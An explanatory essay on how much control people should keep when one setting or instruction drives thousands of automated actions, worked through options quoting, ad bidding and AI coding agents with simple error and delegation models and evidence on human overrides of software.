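# Which decisions people should keep when AI carries out thousands of actions from one instruction

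## How one decision comes to drive thousands of automated actions

In much of the work that people hand to computers, a person sets a goal, a number or a rule, and software works out from it a long series of actions that nobody reviews one by one. With a household thermostat, someone picks 20 degrees once, and the device switches the boiler on and off for the rest of the winter. Financial markets and online advertising have worked this way for years, with far more money depending on each number. Since about 2025, the same pattern has spread to office and engineering work, because AI models can now operate computers on their own for hours at a time.

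A goal, number or rule of this kind is a setting, which engineers and traders call a "parameter". A derived action is a single trade, bid, purchase or command that software works out from a setting without a fresh human decision. For the thermostat, 20 degrees is the setting and each firing of the boiler is a derived action. People are generally comfortable letting the boiler run unattended. The harder cases are derived actions that spend money or change other people's files, and happen too fast for a person to follow.

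### Three cases

An options trader offers to buy and sell options all day. An option is a contract that gives its holder the right to buy or sell something, such as a share, at an agreed price. Its value depends heavily on volatility, which is how far the share price is likely to swing before the contract expires. Nobody can observe this in advance, so the trader estimates it, and software uses the estimate to set a buying price and a selling price for every option the trader deals in. When the trader changes the estimate, thousands of these prices change within moments.

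An advertiser pays a search engine to show advertisements and wants sales in return. Such a sale is called a conversion, a term that covers any customer action the advertiser pays to obtain and its tracking records. The advertiser gives bidding software a target cost per conversion, say $40, and a daily budget that limits how fast it can spend. Each time someone types a relevant search, the search engine auctions the advertising space, and the software estimates the chance that the person will buy after clicking. In the simplest scheme, it multiplies that chance by the target, so a 2% chance gives a bid of $0.80 per click and a 5% chance gives $2.00. The advertiser later sees totals but not the individual auctions.

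A manager gives one instruction to many AI agents, which are AI models that plan and act with tools over many steps toward a goal someone has set. The Executive Brief's *Anthropic says 80% of its production code is Claude-written* describes something close to this at Anthropic, which develops Claude. In April 2026, an engineer there used Claude on a persistent class of errors in an API, an interface that programs use to exchange data. Claude shipped more than 800 fixes, and the error rate fell by a factor of 1,000. The engineer estimated that a human developer would have needed four years, but this is one person's guess about their own project.

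### Fan-out and chains

The number of derived actions that depend on one setting is its fan-out. For the trader, a standard approximation shows how the dependence works. If the agreed price in the option equals today's share price, then roughly

value ≈ 0.4 × share price × volatility × √(years left)

With the share at $100 and three months left, the option is worth about $4.00 at a volatility estimate of 20% and about $4.40 at 22%. The higher estimate also raises the value of every other option on the share, though by different amounts. Suppose the share has options at fifty agreed prices and twelve expiry dates. Each combination comes as a right to buy and a right to sell, and the trader quotes two prices for each, so one volatility estimate affects 2,400 quotes.

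Trading firms keep their real quoting models secret, but Lucic and Tse published one for a whole portfolio in *Option market-making and vol arbitrage*. The model compares the trader's own estimate of volatility with the volatility implied by current market prices. It uses the gap to calculate an expected profit on each option, and the buying and selling prices depend on that profit. Tse explains in Risk.net's article on the model, *A market-making model for an options portfolio*, that the software usually recalculates quotes far more often than it refreshes the volatility figures from the market. The trader's own estimate, which draws on company news and the state of the economy, presumably changes even more slowly. The fan-out of a volatility estimate is therefore larger than 2,400, because it includes every new round of quotes until someone revisits the estimate.

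In a chain, by contrast, each step builds on the result of the last. An agent reads an error log, guesses the cause, edits a file based on that guess, runs a test and edits again. If the guess was wrong, every later step builds on the mistake. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports an example from the team behind Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in which a proposed code change went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight. Those rounds form a single chain if each one started from the change as the previous round had left it. The 800 fixes to the API look more like fan-out, with one instruction about one class of error applied in 800 places.

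Chains and fan-out need checks in different places. In a chain, a person can step in between two steps and catch a mistake before it travels further. Fan-out has no such point, because a wrong volatility estimate pushes every quote the same way at once. A person who inspects the 2,400 quotes one at a time finds prices that agree with each other, so the check needs to be on the estimate.

Real systems mix fan-out and chains to some degree. The advertiser's morning clicks use up money that the afternoon's bids would have spent, and the trader's completed trades change the portfolio that later quotes have to protect. Agents mix the two most. Wheatley (2026) notes in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that people hand work to agents, which then delegate dozens of separate tasks to sub-agents. If a manager's instruction goes to 20 agents, each agent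 hands out 30 tasks and each task takes 50 commands, that instruction leads to 30,000 commands in 600 chains.

### Six things a person can hold

Control over a system like this has six parts, which can be split among different people or between a person and software.

| What someone can hold | Options trader | Advertiser | Manager of agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| The goal | Earn money on the gap between buying and selling prices, at a risk the firm accepts | Profitable sales | Software that works |
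| The settings | Volatility estimate | Target cost, budget | The instruction, the number of agents |
| The limits | Largest position the desk may build up | Highest bid per click | Files and accounts the agents may not touch |
| Approval of single actions | Consent to one unusually large trade | Consent to one new advertisement | Consent before an agent deletes a database |
| The right to change a setting | Revising the estimate in the middle of the day | Raising the target | Rewriting the instruction while agents run |
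| The right to stop the system | Withdrawing all quotes | Pausing the campaign | Halting every agent |

Strictly speaking, the goal is also a setting, but it is listed separately because people judge the other settings by it. For example, whether a target of $40 per sale is sensible depends on what the advertiser earns from a sale. The budget is both a setting and a limit, because the software uses it to pace bids and it also caps spending. Choosing a setting is also different from having the right to change it. A trader may pick the volatility estimate in the morning and leave software free to adjust it all afternoon, so the trader's number may no longer be in use by the close.

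Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* that people using AI agents state the outcome they want much more explicitly than who has authority over what along the way. For instance, a user may authorise an agent to gather information and expect to keep the consequential decisions, but never say so. The agent then has to work out when to act, when to ask and when to hand control back, perhaps with some actions already under way.

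Some evidence suggests that people want a mixture when asked. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 US adults who had used AI before. Each respondent judged nine scenarios from a pool of 45, one from each of nine areas of life. In their written answers, respondents often favoured letting the AI do most of the work while a person kept some involvement, oversight or the final say. The researchers conclude that delegation is a configuration of execution, collaboration, leadership and authority, which is similar to the six pieces above. The scenarios were hypothetical and mostly domestic (travel booking, recipes, symptoms), so the survey is a guide to what people say they would like but provides no evidence that the mixture works on a trading desk.

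Asking how to distribute the six is therefore more useful than asking whether there is a human "in the loop", a more familiar question that comes from an older way of describing automation.

### Levels of automation, and the loop

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) recounts that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew up a ten-level scale of automation in 1978 for remotely operated underwater machines. At level 1 the person does everything. At level 5 the computer picks an action and carries it out if the person agrees, and at level 6 it carries the action out unless the person objects in time. At level 7 it acts first and reports afterwards, and at level 10 it runs the whole job on its own. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens refined the idea by splitting a task into four functions (gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting),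 each with its own level of automation. A system could then be highly automated at gathering data but barely automated at deciding.

Both schemes fit a single decision that passes between one person and one machine, but they fit the options trader less well. Gathering prices and posting quotes are plainly automatic, but deciding has two levels at once. The trader may choose the volatility estimate unaided, which is level 1, while the software chooses each of the 2,400 quotes that depend on it and posts them without asking, which is level 7 or higher. Newer scales for agents have the same problem. The ARC framework adopts five levels from Feng and colleagues that describe the user's role, starting with an operator who directs every action. At the fourth level, the user is an approver whom the agent consults only in specified risky situations. These levels help rank agents by how much governance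 they need, which is the framework's purpose, but they don't separate the person who wrote the instruction from the person who can change it or the person who can halt the run.

The "loop" terms are used more loosely. A person is "in the loop" when the system waits for that person before a decision takes effect, and "on the loop" when the system acts by itself while the person watches and can step in. *Interpretable Context Methodology* (2026) lists a third term, "human-in-command", which usually means someone who decides whether, when and how to use the system.

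"In the loop" is a good description of a doctor who considers one diagnosis at a time, but under fan-out it is a poor guide to how much control a person has. An engineer who must click "accept" on each of 800 fixes, but cannot rewrite the instruction behind them or halt the run, is in the loop. The options trader approves no quotes and so is not in the loop, yet has far more control, because the trader sets the estimate, can revise it at any moment and can withdraw every quote. Seeing every action has some value when the actions differ from one another and mistakes are visible on the page. But Mirsky and colleagues point out that repeated requests for approval wear people down, and that passing a decision up to a person achieves little if the person lacks the time, context or expertise to judge it.

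### The scale in late 2026

On September 1, 2026, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, heard rumours that someone had resolved two of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of mathematical questions that carry $1 million each. In response, it set AI agents to work on all the open ones and a few other problems. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), 10,000 agents directed by OpenAI's mathematicians settled the one about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes the company's figures: the agents reached their solution about 88 hours after the first of them started, and sent 2.7 million messages in the process. That is roughly 30,000 messages an hour, or more than eight every second, which is too many for anyone to have read as they were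 sent.

In that project, people mainly set the goal and decided to start. The dispute that followed was also about people's part in it. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on related problems with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, asked OpenAI when it had sent the first prompt and whether its model had trained on, or had access to, the pair's sessions in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. OpenAI replied that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the work before its release, though it could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's usage had helped improve its models.

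Software shows the same pattern as everyday routine. Before Anthropic launched Claude Code in February 2025, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the company's production code, as The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports. By the second quarter of 2026 the share was above 80%. In November Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) gave 90% for the company's code. (The two figures may not count the same code. Anthropic's leadership already estimated more than 90% in the earlier account once it included scripts and experiments.)

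Anthropic's figure for deciding what to build is much lower than its figure for writing code. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) reports that, by the company's own measure, Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development. Wheatley explains that leading means making the more consequential decisions, such as which direction the research should take. People's knowledge also still matters in the work they hand over, since Anthropic's economic research on coding agents found that an agent does more quality work the more understanding a worker brings to it. The 26% comes from the company that sells the product, and what counts as leading is partly a matter of judgement. Still, the gap between 90% and 26% is wide enough to suggest that people at Anthropic have given up the derived actions much faster than the goals.

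InfoQ reports that Claude writes roughly 90% of the code for Claude Code, and the product's team says nobody has a complete mental model of the program. Team members therefore approve changes without fully understanding the system as a whole.

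## How to estimate what one wrong setting costs

Some settings deserve far more of a person's attention than others. On an options desk, the volatility estimate and the interest rate both affect every quote, but a plausible mistake about volatility costs roughly thirty times as much per contract as one about interest rates. You can make estimates like this with a little algebra, which also explains why a mistake in a setting has such different effects from a mistake in a single action.

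### Shared error and independent error

Suppose that N derived actions depend on one setting, and call the error in the setting e. For the trader, e might be a volatility estimate that is two points too high. Action number i then loses

loss_i = s_i × e + u_i

Here s_i is the sensitivity of the action, meaning the dollars it loses for each unit of error in the setting. The shared error e is the same number in every action. The independent error u_i covers whatever goes wrong with action i alone, such as a share price that arrived a moment late for one quote. Adding up all N actions gives

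total loss = e × (sum of s_i) + (sum of u_i)

The variance of the total measures how widely it is likely to swing. Multiplying a random quantity by a fixed number multiplies its variance by the square of that number, and the variances of unrelated quantities simply add. Therefore

var(total) = (sum of s_i)² × var(e) + sum of var(u_i)

If every action has the same sensitivity and the same independent variance, the shared part of this is proportional to N² and the independent part to N. Taking square roots converts both back to dollars, so the shared loss grows in proportion to N and the independent loss only in proportion to the square root of N. With 100 times as many actions, the shared loss is 100 times as large, but the typical independent loss is only 10 times as large because most of the independent variations cancel out.

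The derivation requires the u_i to average zero and be unrelated to each other and to e. The sensitivities must be fixed numbers that do not change with the error. Losses must be proportional to e, which is reasonable for an error of two volatility points but badly wrong if someone types 220% instead of 22%.

Small violations of independence matter a lot when N is large. *Predictive Maps of Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) splits the errors of AI agents into a shared and an independent part in the same way, and shows that if any two errors have correlation ρ, the variance of their total is 1 + (N − 1)ρ times what it would be under independence. For 5,000 actions and a correlation of only 0.01, that factor is about 51, so the total typically varies about seven times as much. Comparing a few actions would not reveal a correlation that small.

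### The options trader's mistake

In the earlier example, the share is at $100, the agreed price is $100 and the option has three months left. By the approximation given earlier, a change of one volatility point changes the option's value by 0.4 × 100 × 0.01 × √0.25, or $0.20 per share. An estimate that is wrong by two points misprices the option by $0.40 per share. A standard contract covers 100 shares, so the loss is $40 per contract, or $200,000 across 5,000 contracts that use the same estimate. If each contract instead had its own unrelated error of $40, some up and some down, the total would typically be off by about $40 × √5,000, or $2,800.

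Splitting the estimate among several traders would reduce the error somewhat. If ten traders each estimated volatility for a tenth of the contracts, and their errors were unrelated, each tenth would be off by about $20,000 and the total typically by $63,000. But traders who read the same news probably make similar mistakes, so the total error would be between $63,000 and $200,000.

Options traders already track the sum of the s_i, which they call vega. It is the change in a portfolio's value when volatility moves by one point. *Algorithmic market making for options* (2019) models a market maker trading 20 options that all gain value as volatility rises. The market maker bids less for further options as the portfolio's vega grows. Because the bids depend on the size of the position, this slows the damage from a volatility estimate that is too high, even if nobody has noticed the error.

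In Lucic and Tse's model, if the trader expects volatility of 22% when market prices imply 20%, the software treats every option on the share as underpriced. *A market-making model for an options portfolio* combines this difference with how many orders usually arrive for each option and how sharply they fall off when the gap between buying and selling prices widens. Order flow differs from option to option, but the trader's view of volatility affects all of them. If that view is wrong, the software misprices the options and also favors buying more of them. Tse's *Optimal option market making and volatility arbitrage* lists a limit on the trading position among the features that users can add to the model.

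The gap between the two volatilities also produces the profit when the trader is right. *Realized Local Volatility Surface* (2025) describes the difference between implied volatility and the volatility that actually occurs as an essential driver of profit and loss in options trading. If a desk ignores the trader's view to avoid this risk, it also gives up any profit from that view.

### Who trades against a wrong price

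The $200,000 estimate is right only if all 5,000 trades were on the losing side. Ignoring the margin the desk adds to its quotes, a trader who values an option at $4.40 when it is worth $4.00 loses $0.40 on each one bought but gains $0.40 on each one sold. So each sensitivity can be positive or negative, and an even mix of purchases and sales would cancel nearly all of the shared error.

Adverse selection prevents an even mix of winning and losing trades, because other people choose whether to trade and do so more often when the price is wrong in their favour. The loss depends on how much more often. For a backtest, *High-frequency dynamics of the implied volatility surface* (2020) assumes that a client trades 68% of the time when the quoted volatility is 1% better for the client, and 64% of the time when it is 1% worse. If requests to buy and to sell are equally common, and we take 1% to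 mean one volatility point, 5,000 trades would include only about 150 more losing trades than winning ones, and a one-point error would cost about $3,000. If every counterparty knew the right price, the same error would cost $100,000.

The 68% and 64% are inputs the researchers chose, and they describe clients who hardly react to price. Professional traders with better estimates would sell to the desk all day and buy nothing. This breaks the assumption of fixed sensitivities, because the signed sum of the s_i is largest when the error is largest. The one-sided figure is therefore safer to plan with.

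Advertising auctions have a similar problem. If software overrates the chance that certain visitors will buy, perhaps because the tracking miscounts conversions, it bids too much for them and wins more of those auctions. When agents edit a company's own files, there is usually no counterparty to take advantage of their mistakes, so the plain sum is a more accurate estimate.

### The loss grows until someone stops it

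A wrong setting goes on producing wrong actions, so

loss = actions per minute × loss per action × minutes until someone stops it

A desk that trades 50 mispriced contracts a minute and loses $40 on each loses $2,000 a minute, or $200,000 in an hour and 40 minutes. Losses can also grow much faster. In 2012, the US trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes when its software sent out unintended orders.

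The time it takes to notice a wrong setting often varies more from one setting to another than the loss per action does. The options trader may see a loss within hours, once the desk compares its positions with market prices. The advertiser may have to wait for weekly totals. A bad instruction to agents can go unnoticed for months if the code they write passes its tests.

### When AI agents share a mistake

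There is no formula for how sensitive an agent is to its instructions, but experiments can compare the effects of shared and local errors. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave teams of agents questions that required facts from several documents. They planted false information either for every agent that read the shared input or for only one agent. They tested three models and six ways of organising a team. The shared falsehood cut accuracy by 16 to 27 percentage points on average, depending on the model, and the local one by about 2 to 4.

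The largest model started out the most accurate, but it still lost 21 to 33 points when every team member was given the same falsehood. The loss also depended on how the team was organised. With one of the smaller models, accuracy fell from 38% to 8% in a mesh workflow, but only from 34% to 28% in a workflow with rounds of feedback. The experiment supports the idea that a team can often correct one misinformed member but has much more trouble when everyone starts from the same falsehood. It does not test the square-root rule itself, because these teams combine their work into one answer instead of adding up separate losses.

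When agents share errors, having more of them check the work and vote can lower the failure rate only so far. Suppose each copy of a model is wrong 10% of the time, and in 30% of cases all the copies are right or wrong together. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) shows that a majority vote then cannot push the failure rate below the product of the two numbers, 3%, however many copies take part. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) points out that agents built from the same model and prompt often share systematic errors. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) finds that varying the prompts can't remove errors that come from the shared model.

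Using different models lowers the minimum error rate but doesn't bring it to zero. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) looked at 67 models on 330 mathematics problems and found 17 problems, about 5%, that every model got wrong. With so few problems, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%. A statistical model fitted to how often pairs of models fail together predicted only half the observed rate, so pairwise comparisons can make a panel of checkers look safer than it is.

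All of these floors come from errors in the models. A mistake in the instruction is harder to catch, because even perfect checkers will approve the work if they judge it against the same wrong instruction.

### Chains fail differently

In a chain of actions, one bad step can ruin everything after it. If each step succeeds with probability p and any failure ruins the whole chain, a chain of n steps succeeds with probability p^n. At 99% reliability per step, a 100-step chain succeeds about 37% of the time, and at 99.9% it succeeds about 90% of the time.

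*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) calculates how long a task can be before its chance of success drops to some level s. If each step succeeds with probability p, the limit is roughly ln(s) / ln(p) steps. For a 50% chance of success, that is 69 steps at 99% reliability per step and 693 at 99.9%, so a small gain in reliability allows a much longer task. The formula assumes that every step has the same chance of success, that steps are independent and that the model never corrects itself, but real agents violate all three assumptions.

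Earlier mistakes can make later ones more likely. Sinha and colleagues had models keep a running total over many turns, then altered the record of earlier turns to contain more or fewer mistakes. The more mistakes the record contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Using a larger model did not help, but models that reasoned before answering did not show this effect.

How much reliability falls on longer tasks also depends on the type of work. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) reports 23,392 runs of ten open-source models on tasks of different lengths. In software engineering, the average score for partial completion fell from 0.90 on tasks that take a person up to five minutes to 0.44 on tasks of two hours or more. In document processing, it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. A single reliability figure for both types of work would have been badly wrong for one of them.

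Researchers also disagree about whether the risk of failure changes during a task. Ord proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that it stays constant, giving each agent a half-life, but later concluded that it falls as the task goes on. Zhao shows in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) that the usual data cannot settle the question. If the risk is constant within every task but some tasks are harder than others, the overall risk still appears to fall, because the successes at long durations come mostly from the easier tasks. Repeated runs of the same task are more informative. Zhao's analysis of such runs found evidence against a falling risk in one data set and mixed results in a later one, but it relies on assumptions that the data cannot test. For planning, it seems best to treat p^n as a useful null model and not a law, as *The Horizon Gap*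 (2026) does. That survey adds that long runs tend either to go fine or to fail badly, and that nobody can yet reliably predict which.

### What retries and checks can fix

Retries can make a chain of steps much more reliable, but most of the benefit depends on noticing failures. If each step has a 99% chance of success, 100 steps all succeed 37% of the time. If a check catches every failed step and the agent gets one more try with the same chance of success, a step fails only once in 10,000 times, and all 100 succeed 99% of the time. If the check catches only half of the failures, that figure falls to about 60%.

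*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how much recovery matters when errors linger. In its model, each step of an error-free run has a 3% chance of introducing an error. Once a run contains an error, each step has a 5% chance of making the failure permanent. Without recovery, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. If each step after an error also has a 25% chance of recovery, about 60% survive, even though error-free runs still pick up errors at the same rate.

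Real agents seem to miss many chances to recover from mistakes. Wang and colleagues used an AI model to annotate 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the mistake before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. The sample leaves out successful runs, so it can't show how often agents recover. *ASIWorld* (2026), which tests agents in a simulated survival world, found that most agents eventually recover from explicit errors but struggle when they get no error signal.

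Wrong settings seldom produce an error message, because commands that follow a mistaken instruction usually run normally. A retry follows the same instruction again. In 56 of the 95 failed runs, the fault was in a plan or policy, so restoring the agent to an earlier state would only have repeated the fault. Retries can also cause new damage. Wang and colleagues cite a benchmark in which agents that retried after losing a confirmation duplicated an outside action in 53% of trials.

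Checks between agents also help with some errors more than others. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested this with 260 combinations of model, task set and team structure, using six task sets and nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They gave every team structure the same tools, instructions and overall computing budget. In the "independent" teams, three agents worked separately and a final step joined their outputs without comparing them. In the "centralized" teams, a coordinating agent assigned work to three others and checked what came back.

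Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times relative to a single agent, and centralized teams 4.4 times. These figures are estimates of how much extra work coordination failures cause, based on the text agents generate as they work, not counts of wrong answers. Failure rates differed much less. Single agents completed 46.6% of tasks, independent teams 37.0% and centralized teams 46.3%, so independent teams failed about 1.2 times as often as single agents, and centralized teams about equally often. The amplification figure also had no significant effect on performance once the researchers accounted for other features of the teams.

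*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) cites the 17.2 and 4.4 figures and includes a theorem that helps to interpret them. If agents make independent errors and any one error spoils the result, a team of n agents fails at most n times as often as one agent, so three agents could not reach 17 on that measure.

The kind of task made a larger difference. On financial analysis, centralized teams raised the success rate from 35% to 63% because agents could research separate parts of a question at the same time. On crafting tasks from the game Minecraft, where each move depends on the last, independent teams lowered the success rate from 57% to 17%. The models are from 2025, so these rates are out of date, but the contrast between parallel and sequential work will probably last longer. A coordinator can catch an error that one agent makes on its own by comparing its work with another agent's.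 If all the agents received the same wrong brief, that comparison won't reveal the error.

### How to rank the settings

Before deciding who should hold each setting, it helps to put a rough price on getting it wrong:

1. List the settings. Include defaults that came with the software and numbers that arrive automatically from a data feed, since people forget about these.
2. Count the derived actions per hour that depend on each one.
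3. Estimate the sensitivity, which is the loss per action for one unit of error. If there is no formula, change the setting slightly in a test copy and compare the results.
4. Pick a plausible error. Past values are a good guide: look for the size of mistake that occurred about one time in twenty.
5. Estimate the time to detection, meaning the hours until someone notices the mistake and stops it. If there is no record of past mistakes, use the date of the first routine report that would reveal one.
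6. Multiply the four numbers and sort the list. If some settings change every hour and others once a year, also multiply by the number of such mistakes to expect in a year.

Here is the result for an imaginary options desk that trades 300 contracts an hour, 6.5 hours a day, all similar to the one in the earlier example.

| Setting | Plausible error | Loss per contract | Time to detection | Total cost |
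|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin added to each quote | 5 cents too low | $5 | 5 days | $49,000 |
| Volatility estimate | 2 points | $40 | 2 hours | $24,000 |
| Interest rate | 0.1 percentage points | $1.20 | 5 days | $12,000 |

The margin ranks first, even though a wrong margin costs only $5 per contract, because a desk that quotes slightly generous prices looks busy and healthy, so the error can go unnoticed for days. The ranking depends heavily on the detection times, which are probably the least certain numbers in the table. If the desk took a full trading day to notice a wrong volatility estimate, the error would cost $78,000 and volatility would rank first.

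The volatility figure holds only if every trade is on the losing side. The margin figure doesn't depend on this, because the desk gives up five cents whether it buys or sells. The interest rate figure is an upper bound. When rates rise, rights to buy gain value and rights to sell lose it, so the errors partly cancel in a mixed portfolio.

The same steps work for the advertiser. Suppose it sets a target cost per conversion of $40 when $30 would have been right. If it uses the simple bidding scheme described earlier and pays what it bids, each sale costs about $10 too much. At 50 sales a day, a mistake that lasts two weeks costs about $7,000.

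For agents, the sensitivity is the hard part to estimate. Yu and colleagues' method can measure it by running the same task with and without a deliberate error in the common brief and comparing the results. When they measured how individual agents respond to errors, their estimates varied only about a fifth as much with 100 measurements as with five. A manager can start with far fewer than 100, since the aim is to separate instructions whose errors would cost $1,000 from those whose errors would cost $100,000.

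Some settings also depend on a common source. If the volatility estimate and the position limit both use the same data feed, an error in the feed makes both wrong, and the limit may fail just when the desk needs it. The feed should have its own row in the table, with a cost that covers everything that depends on it.

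## How to choose which settings stay with people

Ranking settings by cost shows which mistakes would do the most damage, but not whether a person or software would make fewer of them. On the imaginary options desk, the most expensive mistake was setting the margin five cents too low. Whether a trader or software should choose the margin depends on how far off each would be.

### A simple model of delegation

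Economists studied this comparison long before AI, with a boss and a subordinate instead of a person and software. The subordinate knows the right decision and the boss does not, but the subordinate is biased, as a sales manager might be towards larger budgets. The boss should hand over the decision if the subordinate's bias does less damage than the boss's ignorance.

Suppose the right target cost per conversion for an advertiser moves between $33 and $47 from week to week, with every value equally likely. An advertiser who cannot follow these movements does best to pick $40 and leave it there. The average squared error of this choice, V, is about 16. Bidding software follows the movements but always ends up $3 too high, perhaps because the tracking counts some sales twice. Its bias b is 3, so its squared error is 9. The rule is

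delegate if b² < V

Since 9 is less than 16, the software should set the target. Then the advertiser launches a new product. The software still relies on sales records for the old one, so its bias rises to 6 and its squared error to 36. The advertiser should now take the decision back, even though it knows no more about the right target than before.

Squaring the errors makes a $6 mistake count four times as much as a $3 one. The answers here would be the same without squaring, because the advertiser misses by $3.50 on average, which is between $3 and $6. Real software also makes random errors, so its average squared error is b² plus their variance.

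Bengt Holmström, who set out much of this theory in 1984, was mainly interested in an arrangement between keeping a decision and giving it away: the subordinate chooses, but only within a permitted range. If the advertiser caps the software's target at $44, the average squared error falls from 9 to about 6.4. The cap takes effect when the right target is above $41, and in those weeks $44 is at most $3 off in either direction. Ricardo Alonso and Niko Matouschek worked out in 2008 when a single unbroken range is the best restriction. (An advertiser who knew the bias exactly would simply subtract $3, but a cap needs only a rough idea of it.)

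The person with the right to make a decision does not always control it. Espinal Maya (2026) recalls in *From Automation to Augmentation* that in 1997 Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole called the right to decide "formal authority" and effective control over the decision "real authority". At Zalando, a European online fashion retailer, software sets most prices, category managers propose discounts that replace some of them, and pricing managers approve the proposals in batches that can contain thousands of products. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024) explain in *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* that the pricing managers check only whether the overall level of discounts suits their country. The pricing managers therefore have formal authority over each price, but the category managers have real authority.

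Espinal Maya also describes a model in which a firm may keep decisions with people even though AI performs better, because workers put less effort into their judgement once AI decides. In that case, V grows after the handover, and taking the decision back later becomes harder.

### What a large fan-out changes

Suppose each unit of squared error costs one cent per auction. Before the product launch, the advertiser's choice costs 16 cents per auction and the software's costs 9 cents. Over 1,000 auctions, that is $160 against $90, and over a million, it is $160,000 against $90,000. Running more auctions multiplies both costs by the same number, so the software remains the better choice however many there are.

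Following the common advice to keep "high-stakes" decisions with people would lose $70,000 here, because it would give the million-auction setting to the advertiser. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and Huang (2025) observe that people often still make the final decision, especially when stakes are high. They offer a statistical method for testing whether a person with AI decides better than either would alone, a comparison missing from the common advice.

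The advice still makes some sense, because studying a setting carefully costs about the same whether it drives a thousand auctions or a million. Suppose a $500 study would let the advertiser cut V from 16 to 4. The advertiser would then do better than the software by 5 cents per auction, so the study would pay for itself after 10,000 auctions. If there will be fewer auctions, the advertiser should leave the setting to the software.

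But the same $500 could pay to repair the tracking, which might remove the software's bias altogether. So it makes sense to spend more on a decision that controls many actions, but the money may be better spent on fixing the software than on having a person decide.

### What favours a person and what favours software

Probably the most common good reason to leave a setting with a person is that the person knows something the software doesn't. *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment* examines store managers who changed the orders proposed by an automated system. The managers seem to have improved the orders by considering in-store handling costs and the extra sales from having more in stock, both of which the system ignored. The researchers then built a method that learned from the managers' changes, and it outperformed the managers. A setting may therefore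 need a person only until someone records the missing information in a form the software can use.

Novelty alone isn't a strong reason to leave a setting with people. A new product makes the software's records less useful, but people may have no experience with it either, so b and V can both rise. People have the advantage if they can learn about the new situation another way, such as by calling a supplier.

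Some settings involve a choice between values, and then the rule has nothing to measure. Should an options desk accept a worse bad month in return for a higher average profit? Software can calculate what each choice would mean, but b and V are distances from a right answer, and here there isn't one until someone decides what the firm wants. The people whose money is at risk should make that choice, or appoint someone to make it. (Some other decisions need a named person for the sake of legitimacy, even if software would make them more accurately.)

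Software has the advantage of speed. A person cannot price 2,400 quotes in a second, and a person's decision goes out of date while they are busy with something else, so V should include the error that builds up between revisions.

Reversible decisions are good candidates for software because a firm can find out how large b is with little loss. It can let the software choose for a while, check the results and reverse the choices if they are bad. Trying this with an irreversible decision may do lasting damage. Average errors are also a poor guide when one very large mistake could ruin the firm. Even in these cases, a person doesn't always need to hold the setting, since the firm can instead ask a person to approve the few derived actions that nobody could undo.

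It also matters whether anyone can check the result. If the outcome is clear within days, the firm can measure the software's bias and correct it. AI models are also better at tasks with checkable results. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. The desk can check its margin on an options quote by comparing trades and profits at different margins. The decision to start trading options on a new kind of asset is much more open-ended, and a year of good results might owe a lot to luck.

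### What happened when people overrode software

Overrides are a good way to estimate V and b, because they provide two answers to the same question. Companies have been overriding software longest in demand forecasting. For *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, Fildes and Goodwin (2007) collected more than 60,000 forecasts from four supply-chain companies based in Britain. People had adjusted 75% of the software's forecasts. Large adjustments tended to improve accuracy, while small ones made little difference or reduced it. Fildes and Goodwin suggest that large changes take nerve, so forecasters make them only when they have good information.

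Reductions also helped much more than increases. Outside the one retailer in the sample, more than a third of the increases went in the wrong direction. Adjustments at these companies lowered the average percentage error by 3.6 percentage points, but allowing only reductions would have lowered it by more than 20. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) confirmed both patterns in a fuller analysis and attributed the difference to optimism.

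Some of what looks like human error in data on forecast adjustments is disagreement about the goal. At the retailer, upward adjustments appeared to double the error, from 32% to 65%. But the forecasters were often entering the amount of stock that would rarely run out rather than the most likely demand, and they had never agreed on what "forecast" meant.

These results are old, and forecasting software has improved. *Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2024) updates the evidence with about 147,000 forecasts pooled from six studies. Adjustments typically improved accuracy and bias for only just over half of the products.

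Saravanan Kesavan and Tarun Kushwaha measured profits instead of accuracy in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* (2020). A US car parts retailer used software to flag weak products for removal from its stores, and its buyers rejected more than half of the recommendations. For 12 months, the researchers let these overrides take effect in randomly chosen stores and ignored them in others. Overrides lowered profits by 5.77%. But they raised profits by more than 23% for products new to the market, according to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021).

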